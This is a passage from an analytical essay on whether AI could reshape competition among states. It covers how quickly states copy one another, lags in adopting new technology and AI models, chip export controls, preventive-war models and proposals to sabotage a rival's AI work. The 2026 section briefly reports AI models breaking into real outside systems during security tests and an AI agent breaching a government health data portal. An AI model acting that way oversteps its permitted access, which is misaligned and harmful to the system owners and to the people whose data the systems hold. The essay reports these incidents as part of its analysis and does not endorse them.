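### Does a small share matter if the state survives?

In the example with 30 per cent growth, the other states' share of world output falls from 75 per cent to 10 per cent in fourteen years, but their output rises by about half, so they become poorer only relative to the leader. If the leader were the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people, the other 96 per cent would still live under their own governments. The American way of running a country would be no more common than before by number of states or people, although it would account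 for about 90 per cent of world output.

A small share of world output does not by itself take away a state's freedom to choose. New Zealand produces about 0.2 per cent of world output and makes its own laws. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, has pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's and a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Most small states have no nuclear weapons and depend on larger states continuing to leave them alone.

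The slower-growing states could also lose a lot without being attacked. The leader could outbid them for minerals, chips and skilled people, and would have far more say over any rules about AI or space. Their citizens might also tire of being left behind, as East Germans did beside a much richer West Germany, so a growth gap can eliminate a state without a war.

Rendall distinguishes between a state's survival and its influence. A state that kept people rather than AI in its offices and army, and ended up with a thousandth of world output, would have been selected against as a power, much as Sweden was when it dropped out of great-power competition. Its arrangements would have little effect on how the rest of the world used AI. But it would be evidence against the claim that competition forces every government to follow the leader, for as long as its neighbours let it survive and its citizens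 wanted to keep it.

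## Can states copy one another fast enough?

A state whose rivals are outgrowing it can copy what they do. If copying is quick, a better arrangement can become common before differences in growth have shifted much power, and without any state disappearing. Quick copying would also weaken selection, because states would not stay different for long.

### Copying a successful neighbour

*Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) describes how a good practice can spread among groups without any group dying out. *Boyd and Richerson's group selection* (Collins, 2012) retells one of their examples, about drinking. Some groups disapprove of drink and others tolerate it. People whose norms differ irritate each other, so each group tends to settle on one norm. The disapproving groups drink less and are better off. People in tolerant groups sometimes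 meet these richer neighbours and copy them. Once enough of them do, disapproval becomes the easier norm to live with in their group too, and the rest adopt it. That group then influences its own neighbours.

Boyd and colleagues found that this cascade works if people copy only from a few neighbouring groups. If they copy from all groups equally, too few people in any one group see the better norm for the group to adopt it, and the norm doesn't spread beyond where it began.

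They also simulated the alternative, in which failed groups die out. One group in fifty starts with the better norm, and a group without it has a 1.5 per cent chance of extinction each year. When a group dies out, settlers from one surviving group take over its land. The better norm does spread, but the formula for elimination gives about 400 years for it to reach 90 per cent of the groups.

Copying can be much faster. Suppose that each state with a better arrangement gains one imitator every five years. The number of such states then doubles every five years and goes from one to 195 in 38 years. If the number doubles every six months instead, this takes less than four years.

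Copying also lets groups combine good norms that arose in different places, as Boyd and Richerson point out, whereas a conqueror usually brings only its own arrangements. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Japan modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and then on Germany's.

Collins doubts that this process is really selection between groups, because a norm can spread inside a new group only if it benefits the people who take it up. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* similarly distinguishes conquest, which acts on whole groups, from copying, which is a series of decisions by individuals. Whatever the process is called, the objection matters for states because, as in the spread of citizen armies, the people who decide whether to copy a rival may lose their positions through a reform that would strengthen the state. In the model, people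 copy whatever seems beneficial to them, so it probably overstates how easily states copy one another.

### When copies go out of date

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988) that copying has another limit. He imagined an animal called the snerdwump, which has to choose between two behaviours, only one of which suits the environment at any time. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which one it is, but the effort of learning lowers their fitness. Others copy a random member of the previous generation. Each generation, the environment is disturbed with probability u, after which the two behaviours are equally likely to be right.

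When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has checked the environment recently, so copiers get up-to-date information with little effort. If everyone copied, nobody would check, and the information would eventually be many generations old.

Let p be the share of copiers. The chance that a copied behaviour goes back to an animal that checked τ generations ago is p^(τ−1) × (1 − p). The chance that no disturbance has happened since then is (1 − u)^τ. Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of τ gives the copier's average gain, as a fraction of the full benefit of behaving correctly:

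(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

An animal that checks for itself gains 1 − c, where c is the fraction of the same benefit lost to checking. Natural selection favours copying until copiers and checkers gain the same amount. Copying spreads because it helps the first animals that do it, but the population ends up no better off than if nobody copied. In Rogers's illustration, c is 0.9 and u is 0.8, so 56 per cent of the population ends up copying and the average gain is 0.1, the same as with no copying.

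Governments can do better than snerdwumps, because they can choose whom to copy and check whether a practice still works. But they cannot avoid the delay between a rival's first success and their own effective use of the same practice. Rogers's term for the chance of no disturbance gives a simple way to see how much that delay matters. If the best practice changes with a chance u each year, a practice that a state copies after a years is still the best one with a probability of:

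(1 − u)^a

| Copying lag | u = 5% a year | u = 20% a year | u = 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 97% | 89% | 71% |
| 2 years | 90% | 64% | 25% |
| 5 years | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| 10 years | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |

In the age of mass armies, a state could copy others slowly and still do well. If the best way to raise an army changes about once in 150 years, a practice copied after thirty years is still the best one more than four times in five. If the best practice has an even chance of changing each year, a government that takes ten years to copy it will almost certainly adopt an outdated one, while a government that takes six months will usually adopt one that is still the best. Even then, half of the copies that are current when adopted will be out of date a year later.

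The calculation treats a practice as either right or useless, which is often too harsh. A tax office that runs last year's AI model may work nearly as well as one that runs this year's, and much better than one that runs none. The difference can matter more in war, where a defence against last year's drones may fail completely against this year's.

Rogers's model also bears on Hanson's worry that the world has too few independent experiments. If every government copies the same admired example, none of them finds out for itself whether the example still works. At least one state has to keep taking on the burden of experimenting, and the others benefit without sharing it.

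### When do governments learn?

Sharman, who compared the death rates of states and firms, thinks states seldom learn well because learning has five demanding conditions. Governments need frequent feedback on their choices and strong incentives to learn. The causes of success and failure have to be clear, and the environment has to change slowly enough that old lessons still apply. Reform also has to be easy enough for governments to act on what they learn.

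War between great powers rarely meets these conditions. Prussia and its German allies beat France in 1870–71, although France was richer and had been the leading military power on the continent. Many foreign officers credited the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of trained officers who planned campaigns in peacetime. The French army had nothing comparable. But the Germans also put more men in the field, had better artillery and made better use of their railways. One war could not show how much each advantage had contributed, and the great powers of Europe did not fight one another again until 1914.

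Sharman argues that learning works only where states face a real threat of elimination. If badly organised states survive anyway, nothing corrects their mistakes. Governments then copy the institutions that other people expect a modern state to have, because those institutions look legitimate.

The armies of Latin America seem to fit this argument. Chile hired a Prussian officer, Emil Körner, in 1885, and his pupils studied German methods of tactics, map-reading and staff work. Chilean soldiers also adopted German uniforms, including the spiked helmet, which cadets at Chile's military academy still wear on parade. Chilean officers later carried the system to Ecuador, Colombia and El Salvador. The helmet had no military value in these countries, so its spread is hard to explain except by their armies' wish to look serious.

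The training is harder to dismiss. The political scientist João Resende-Santos argues in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007) that the larger South American states copied Germany because they feared each other. Chile had taken territory from Peru and Bolivia in the war of 1879–83 and expected them to want it back. It also came close to war with Argentina over their border around 1900. The dates of the reforms fit rivalry better than fashion. Chile introduced conscription in 1900, and Argentina, which had already opened a war academy with German instructors, did so in 1901. Brazil faced less danger and reformed later.

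None of these states was at much risk of elimination, since no recognised South American state died in this period. Chile and Argentina therefore count against the strict form of Sharman's claim. The prospect of losing a province can push a government to reform even when its state would survive the loss.

The larger problem was finding out whether the copied methods worked. Körner joined the rebels in Chile's civil war of 1891, and the army he helped to train won, which made his methods look good. Chile has not fought another state since. Bolivia put its army under a German officer, Hans Kundt, and faced a much harsher test when it fought Paraguay over the Chaco region in 1932–35. Bolivia had about three times as many people and more modern weapons, but Kundt's frontal attacks on fortified positions killed or wounded thousands of its men, and it lost most of the disputed land. After twenty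 years of German training, Bolivia's government had gone to war without knowing whether its army could fight in dry, roadless scrubland.

### How long has copying taken?

Economists have measured how long technologies take to reach different countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers fifteen technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, extends the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average of 41 years.

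Both groups of economists had to infer when each country began using a technology, because few countries recorded it. The use of a new technology usually grows steeply at first and then levels off. If use is still growing steeply in a country after it has levelled off in America, that country probably started later. Comin and Hobijn could use only about two-thirds of their estimates, and Fink and colleagues only 57 per cent. Many of the unusable estimates placed a country's adoption of a technology more than ten years before the technology was invented.

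| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Fink and colleagues measure these lags from the invention, so they include the time before even the leading country made much use of it. The copying lag starts later, when the leader adopts the technology. Comin and Hobijn estimate in a 2008 draft that the United States began using steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan was 88 years behind the United States and 113 years behind the invention. It later caught up, adopting twentieth-century technologies about as early as the United States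 did. Comin and Hobijn also find that a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention, and that this acceleration began long before the digital age.

Adoption lags have fallen, but the newest figures exaggerate the fall. Fink and colleagues' data on 4G run from 2012 to 2023, so a country that needs thirty years to adopt 4G cannot appear in them yet. Their figures also count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, so a government can meet that standard by licensing a few companies to put up masts.

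A country can also adopt a technology early but use it little. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. The average country in their sample began using the internet only six years after its invention but reached about 44 per cent of the intensity of advanced economies. Across inventions up to 1990, the lag in first adoption shrank, but later inventions tended to have a wider gap in use, with mobile networks the main exception.

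Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, estimate that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology closes at 4 per cent a year. At that rate, half of the gap closes in 17 years and nine-tenths in 58. They also find that mostly the same countries lead and lag from one technology to the next. A state that was slow to use electricity and computers is therefore likely to be slow to use AI, unless AI is much easier to adopt.

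States have copied military organisation at very different speeds. Japan created a general staff on the German model in 1878, seven years after Prussia defeated France. France also reformed its army in the 1870s. American officers studied the Prussian system closely, and Schifferle's *The Prussian and American General Staffs* traces their attempts at reform from 1871 to 1898. But the United States set up a general staff only in 1903, after the Spanish-American War had exposed poor army planning. In Britain, the writer Spenser Wilkinson proposed a general staff in 1890, but the army did not have a full one until 1906, after its early defeats in the Boer War.

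The order in which these states reformed broadly supports Sharman's argument about incentives. Japan feared the Western powers, and its government had just fought a serious rebellion. The United States and Britain had oceans or a strong navy to protect them, so they could put off reform for a generation.

Every great power had a general staff by 1906, after 35 years of copying, although Washington and London were slow to adopt one. If general staffs had spread only through the conquest of states without them, they would have taken about four centuries to become as common among eight powers, at the pre-1945 rate of conquest.

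States have copied weapons faster than forms of military organisation. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such differences by how much money an innovation requires and how much an armed force must change the way it trains, promotes and commands people. He argues that organisational change is often the harder obstacle. Germany already had shipyards, gunners and admirals, so it could build the new type of battleship without reorganising its navy.

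### How far behind are the followers in AI?

AI developers have copied each other much faster than these states did. OpenAI released a first version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers could run it.

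Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only about three months behind the best models of any kind. The open-weight gap is probably smaller because Meta, an American company, made some of the leading open-weight models in those years.

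Open-weight models have stayed months behind the best closed models. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the top open-weight model on one independent index in early December 2026. Moonshot had launched the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. A foreign government with enough chips could therefore run the same model as Moonshot twelve days after its launch, which is faster than any state has copied another's general staff.

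This measure may understate the lag. Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests, and two models with similar test scores can differ in practical work. In Hong's trial for Epoch, Claude Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of test results. The usual estimates also start from the day a company releases a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so anyone who began copying it at release was already seven months behind OpenAI's staff.

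The lag is short partly because developers can train a model on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. They send a strong model many thousands of questions and train their own model to give similar answers. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

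Distillation works only if the copier can query the model. If a company kept its best model for its own research, rivals couldn't distill it, though they might still learn from the company's publications or from staff who changed jobs. Distillation also tends to keep the copier behind, because someone else has to build the better model first, just as Rogers's copiers needed someone to check the environment. To overtake the leader, a company needs to make discoveries of its own.

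AI models come closer than armies to meeting Sharman's conditions. Developers get feedback from tests and customers within days, have strong commercial reasons to learn, and can replace a model without a parliament's approval. They can also identify causes fairly clearly by training two small models that differ in one respect and comparing them. But AI fails the condition of slow change, since a leading model may stay ahead for only a few months. Even at that pace, a six-month lag preserves most of the benefit, but a five-year lag does not.

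American companies are now copying from China. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. A report by two Republican House committee chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. It called the trend a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

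Such rules could lengthen the lag for governments even where companies copy freely. A state that trusts neither American nor Chinese models has to build its own or wait for an ally's. Open weights let it run a foreign model on its own computers, so the supplier cannot switch the model off or read the state's data. But nobody can yet inspect the weights well enough to be sure the supplier has hidden nothing in them.

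### Chips as a brake

A government that has copied a model still needs chips to run it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Nvidia designed weaker chips that met the limits, such as the H800. The United States restricted the H800 as well in October 2023, but DeepSeek still used H800s to train the model behind R1 in 2024. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue.

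In Epoch AI's incomplete data for May 2025, the United States had about five times as much AI computing capacity as China. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that models become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of the computing power could train an equally good model about a year and a half later.

The measured lag of seven months is less than half that. Chinese developers may have made up the difference by copying, devoting more of their chips to a few models, or finding better methods of their own. National totals are also a poor guide to what one company can use. Still, the calculation suggests that export controls have delayed Chinese models by months rather than many years.

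How widely a state can run AI across the whole country depends partly on how many chips it has. If two states use the same model, the one with a fifth of the chips can run about a fifth as many copies at once. Better algorithms do not close this gap, because the state with more chips can use them too. Chip limits may therefore hold back a follower's AI-dependent economy, or a large force of autonomous weapons, more than they hold back the best model in its laboratory.

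The brake works only while few countries can make advanced chips. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry, but ASML has never delivered its most advanced chipmaking machines there. Smaller states are even less likely to become self-sufficient, and most will have to buy chips or rent computing power in someone else's data centre throughout a short transition.

### Copying a model and reorganising a ministry

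A state can download a model in an afternoon, but it gains nothing from it until officials or officers change how they work. The history of the general staff shows how long that change can take. The United States created its staff by law in 1903. When it entered the First World War in 1917, only about twenty of the staff's officers were on duty in Washington, partly because Congress had limited their number. The army had to build a working staff during the war. Copying the Prussian system therefore took the Americans about 46 years if we count until effective use, rather than the 32 it took to pass the law.

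Japan took the second step more seriously. It had opened a central military academy by 1875, and by 1893 it had sixteen military schools with more than 2,600 students a year. Officers who had studied abroad taught in them. Japan beat China in the war of 1894–95, about sixteen years after it set up its general staff. Even a government eager for reform needed time to train a generation of officers.

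An army that adopts AI may not need a generation to do so, because the AI arrives already trained. The model can also help write the new procedures and teach people to use them. But someone still has to decide which orders a machine may give, who answers for its mistakes, and which officers lose their commands. Congress limited the size of the American staff because many members distrusted a powerful central staff, not because they lacked information about Prussia.

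The war in Ukraine shows how fast armed forces can reorganise when the danger is great. Ukraine created a separate branch for drones and other unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia announced a similar branch in November 2025. By then, both armies had copied each other's drones and countermeasures many times, often within months. The war meets most of Sharman's conditions because feedback comes daily, failure means losing lives and land, and Ukraine faced a real threat of elimination. Few ministries face similar pressure in peacetime.

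The effect of these lags depends on how long the transition takes. In three years, many states could obtain models close to the best, but only those that reformed at wartime speed could rebuild an army or a ministry around them. Ten years would be enough for a government as determined as Japan's to make a good start. In thirty years, even hesitant states could follow if they moved as fast as the Americans and British did in creating their general staffs, but that might not be enough time if they took as long as the Americans did to make theirs work.

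A reorganisation can also go out of date. If the best way to use AI in government had an even chance of changing each year, a ministry that spent seven years on one design would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing with the right one. It would do better to reorganise in small steps and make its AI easy to replace. That can be hard. The American companies adopted Chinese models quickly, but according to the House report, removing them later would take years.

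## Can states act on a danger before experience teaches it?

A government that learns from its rivals has to wait until one of them does something worth learning from, and a short transition leaves little time for that. Chinese developers have recently lagged their rivals by seven months. At that pace, a developer could catch up with a rival's model five times in three years, while a ministry that needs seven years to reorganise would not have finished. Some lessons also come too late, because a state that has been eliminated cannot learn from what happened.

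When events move faster than feedback, governments have to act on forecasts or wait and hope. A forecast can arrive years before the danger, but it's hard to know whether to trust it. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, and after a few hundred days knows how often rain follows a forecast of 70 per cent. Nobody has a record like that for wars between great powers with advanced AI. The political scientist James Fearon discusses this problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND, an American research organisation. Military planners can build simulations, but these rest on many assumptions that no real war has tested. Better AI might improve the simulations, but Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether it had.

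Forecasts can also change faster than governments can respond. A defence ministry that had planned around the AI Futures Project's August 2026 dates would barely have started before it had to plan again because of the November update.

### Why a state might attack a rising rival

The most dangerous way to act on a forecast is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Such wars are puzzling because fighting destroys lives and wealth. If both sides can guess how a war would end, they could agree on roughly that result without fighting.

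*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why a rising state and a declining one might fail to agree on terms that avoid war. The rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength if that saved it from attack now. But no authority above the two states can hold it to the promise, and once it is stronger it will want better terms. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if each side understands the other perfectly. In Fearon's account, the declining state might attack because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack.

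Germany's leaders worried before 1914 about the growth of the Russian army. In principle, Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks this promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. The fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it produced the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

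Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition under which such a deal must fail. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 every year, and the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p this year and p′ next year. If they fight, the declining state loses c_D and the rising state loses c_R, as shares of each year's total. A benefit next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now.

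If the declining state fights now, it can expect 1 − p − c_D a year on average. If it waits, the rising state can buy it off by handing over everything this year. From next year, however, the rising state will not accept less than p′ − c_R, because it could get that much by fighting. The most the declining state can expect from peace is therefore 1 − δ(p′ − c_R). War is the better choice for it if:

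δp′ − p > c_D + δc_R

The left side of the inequality is roughly the size of the coming shift in power, and the right side is what both states save by not fighting. Powell's condition has the same form, with a deal failing when power shifts by more in one period than the two states save by staying at peace.

Let δ be 0.95 and both costs 0.1. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.4 to 0.7 in one year, the left side is 0.265 and the right side is 0.195, so the declining state prefers to fight. If the same rise takes fifteen years, the chance of winning grows by 0.02 a year. The left side is then −0.001 in the first year and falls further after that, so the condition never holds.

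### How fast is too fast?

The formula compares only one year with the next, so it misses rises that take two or three years. If the rise takes n years, the rising state can hand over everything until it is complete, and the declining state still prefers war if:

δⁿ(p′ − c_R) > p + c_D

Here p′ is the rising state's chance of winning at the end of the rise. When n = 1, this condition is the same as the earlier one. With the same numbers, the right side is 0.50, and the left side is 0.57 for a one-year rise, 0.54 for two years, 0.51 for three and 0.49 for four. So a rise of three years or less leads to war, while a slower one allows a deal.

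The cut-off depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In Powell's version, war destroys a fixed share of the total whoever wins. If that share is a fifth, only the one-year rise leads to war. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes every offer, so it keeps all the gains from avoiding war once it is strong. With equivalent losses from war, a steady rise over eleven years still causes war. A rise over fifteen years is slow enough to avoid war in all three calculations. If military power shifted this much over the whole AI transition, a thirty-year transition would be safe by all three calculations and a three-year one dangerous by at least two. The calculations disagree about a ten-year transition.

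The losses from war matter as much as speed. If war caused each side losses worth more than about 28 per cent of what was at stake, the declining state in the example would never prefer war, even if its rival were about to become certain of victory. A nuclear war would cause far greater losses than that. So the model gives little reason to expect the United States or China to start an all-out war over AI, unless its leaders thought the other side could not retaliate, though an attack that would bring smaller losses is easier to imagine.

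### Sabotage instead of war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts attacks of this kind. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human abilities in every area that matters strategically. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to treat a rival's attempt to build it as a threat to their survival, and to sabotage the attempt. A state might corrupt a model's training in secret or destroy the data centre. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The expectation of sabotage should deter every power from trying to dominate the others.

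Sabotage takes far fewer lives and resources than war, so a smaller shift in power could justify it. But war in Powell's model settles the dispute permanently, whereas sabotage usually only delays the rival. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear programme. A state that relied on sabotage to stop a rival's AI would probably have to repeat it, each time against better defences.

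In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

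The result is sensitive to each guess. Raising all three by ten points would bring the total to 39 per cent, and lowering them by ten points would bring it to 15 per cent. The steps also depend on one another, as Delaney acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back. Even so, the estimate shows how many conditions must hold for MAIM to restrain anyone. A six-month delay would erase most of the average American lead of seven months, so modest sabotage could matter if the lead stayed that short.

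One objection is that there is no clear point at which to attack. A nuclear strike is a single event, but a country can add chips to its data centres a few thousand at a time. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, and it would probably send more if it knew that none would be shot down. Vague limits can deter a government that is cautious by habit, but they are less likely to deter one that thinks it is months from winning.

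China might also prefer to let the United States go first. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that Chinese leaders could copy American advances and expect to put them to better use. In that case they would want American laboratories to keep running and would send spies rather than saboteurs. This strategy is plausible as long as the copying lag remains short.

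### Which state would strike first?

RAND researchers have also studied preventive attacks without assuming that states would rely on sabotage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to stop a rival from getting one. They use AGI to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks.

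Powell's condition supports the same conclusion, although the state with the monopoly is winning, because that state starts to decline relative to its rivals once they begin to copy its AI. If a follower's chance of winning a war were about to rise from 0.1 to 0.4 in a year, the left side of the condition would be 0.28, well above 0.195. The leader would also know what its AI could do, because it would already be using it. A state that attacked to prevent a monopoly would be acting on a forecast alone.

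*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It applies Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before anyone has built it. The two views differ mainly over how much leaders will believe. A revised version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first state to develop it will keep its lead.

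In Import AI's view, this creates an awkward choice for anyone who advises governments. Ministers cannot prepare for AI without knowing what it may soon do, but they have a reason to attack if they are convinced it will decide the fate of nations. Mueller also thinks beliefs matter more than the true rate of progress. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks economies and armies would take more than a few years to absorb it, but his being right would not protect anyone if a rival's leaders expected AGI next year.

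Fearon argues in his 2025 essay that such beliefs would be mistaken. A surprise attack could remove all of a nuclear power's weapons only if thousands of steps worked at once against submarines, mobile launchers and decoys. The attacker could never rehearse it, and no leader could know the odds of success. This argument should make a leader doubt any adviser who promises a safe first strike, though it doesn't address whether an AI lead could be decisive in some other way. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

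Sarah Kreps thinks a faster transition might be safer, because the worst misjudgements are likely to happen while nobody knows how close each side is to AGI, and a quick, open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is itself the danger, since companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. Fearon's 1995 paper helps to separate these concerns by giving two reasons why rational states go to war. One is that they hide what they know. Kreps's proposal might help with that if the race really were open, but it would be hard to get rivals to agree to this. The other is the commitment problem, which a faster race makes worse because the balance of power then shifts further each year.

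### Foresight as a reason for restraint

A state that foresees an attack can also avoid giving cause for one. Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength or handing some of it over. European powers used to do this through "compensation", in which a state that won territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. A country leading in AI might be able to do something similar by slowing or sharing its most advanced projects until others felt less threatened.

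*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about the United States. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has strong reasons to stop an American project by force. The paper adds that a race would undermine liberal democracy and make people more likely to lose control of the AI. A government that believed the case for racing should therefore want an agreement. The argument will not persuade a government that thinks its rival cannot respond in time or would cheat on any agreement.

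States have occasionally given up a weapon before seeing it do much harm. In 1995 they agreed on a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them on a large scale. China and the United States both joined later. States probably found this easier because few generals thought such lasers would win a war.

An earlier ban went less well. In 1899 the powers that met at The Hague agreed that for five years they would not drop explosives from balloons. Balloons were hard to steer, so the powers gave up little by agreeing. When they met again in 1907, airships and aeroplanes had begun to look useful, and France, Germany and Russia would not renew the ban. States found it easiest to accept limits while forecasts of the weapon's usefulness were vague, and harder as the weapon improved. An agreement on AI would face the same difficulty, and forecasts about AI have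 already become quite specific.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND project on AGI, proposes mutual restraint and assurance, along with greater resilience, instead of threats of attack. This approach addresses the commitment problem better than MAIM does if each side can see what the other is building. Without a way to check, a promise to slow down would not be credible, just as a Russian promise about the Balkans would not have been.

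### Government action in 2026

Governments took several steps in 2026 before AI had caused large-scale harm. In June, an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that these steps amount to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

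Export controls are meant for dealing with foreign rivals, so the choice to use them suggests that officials had such rivals in mind. The best-known incidents cannot have been the public reason, because Anthropic only began to disclose on 30 July that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). So the withdrawal looks like an act of anticipation, though officials may have known more than the public did. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether they anticipated well, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, as The Information reported.

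Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. By then there were also incidents to cite. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. Experience so far could justify better rules for testing and reporting, but the case for a worldwide framework depends more on a forecast that later incidents will be worse. Developing the framework in a year would be quick for diplomacy, but would still take up a third of a three-year transition.

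The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, relies partly on experience and partly on foresight. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to warn one another about serious incidents, which lets a country learn from an accident elsewhere. They also promised outside testing "where appropriate", which could find a danger before it causes an incident. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web.

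The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Without the two leading countries, it can do little about the rivalry between them that could lead to a preventive attack. The American measures do not restrain that rivalry either, and controls meant to keep AI from China may strengthen Chinese fears of an American monopoly. Of the three efforts, only Guterres's proposal was addressed to both countries, and it was a nonbinding request.

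### Forecasts that were wrong

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new American missiles, gave some of the highest figures. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the presidential election of 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the likely bases, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had.

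Correcting the forecast did not undo its effects. Kennedy's government went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for the American lead, and this brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

The United States built the atomic bomb in large part because scientists there and in Britain mistakenly feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that the German project was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project carried on, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left because the original reason for it no longer applied. By then the project had money, staff and new purposes, including the war with Japan.

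American forecasters then made the opposite error. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they expected danger from its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but inspectors then found no stockpiles. The invasion was the only preventive war among these mistakes, and the hardest to reverse.

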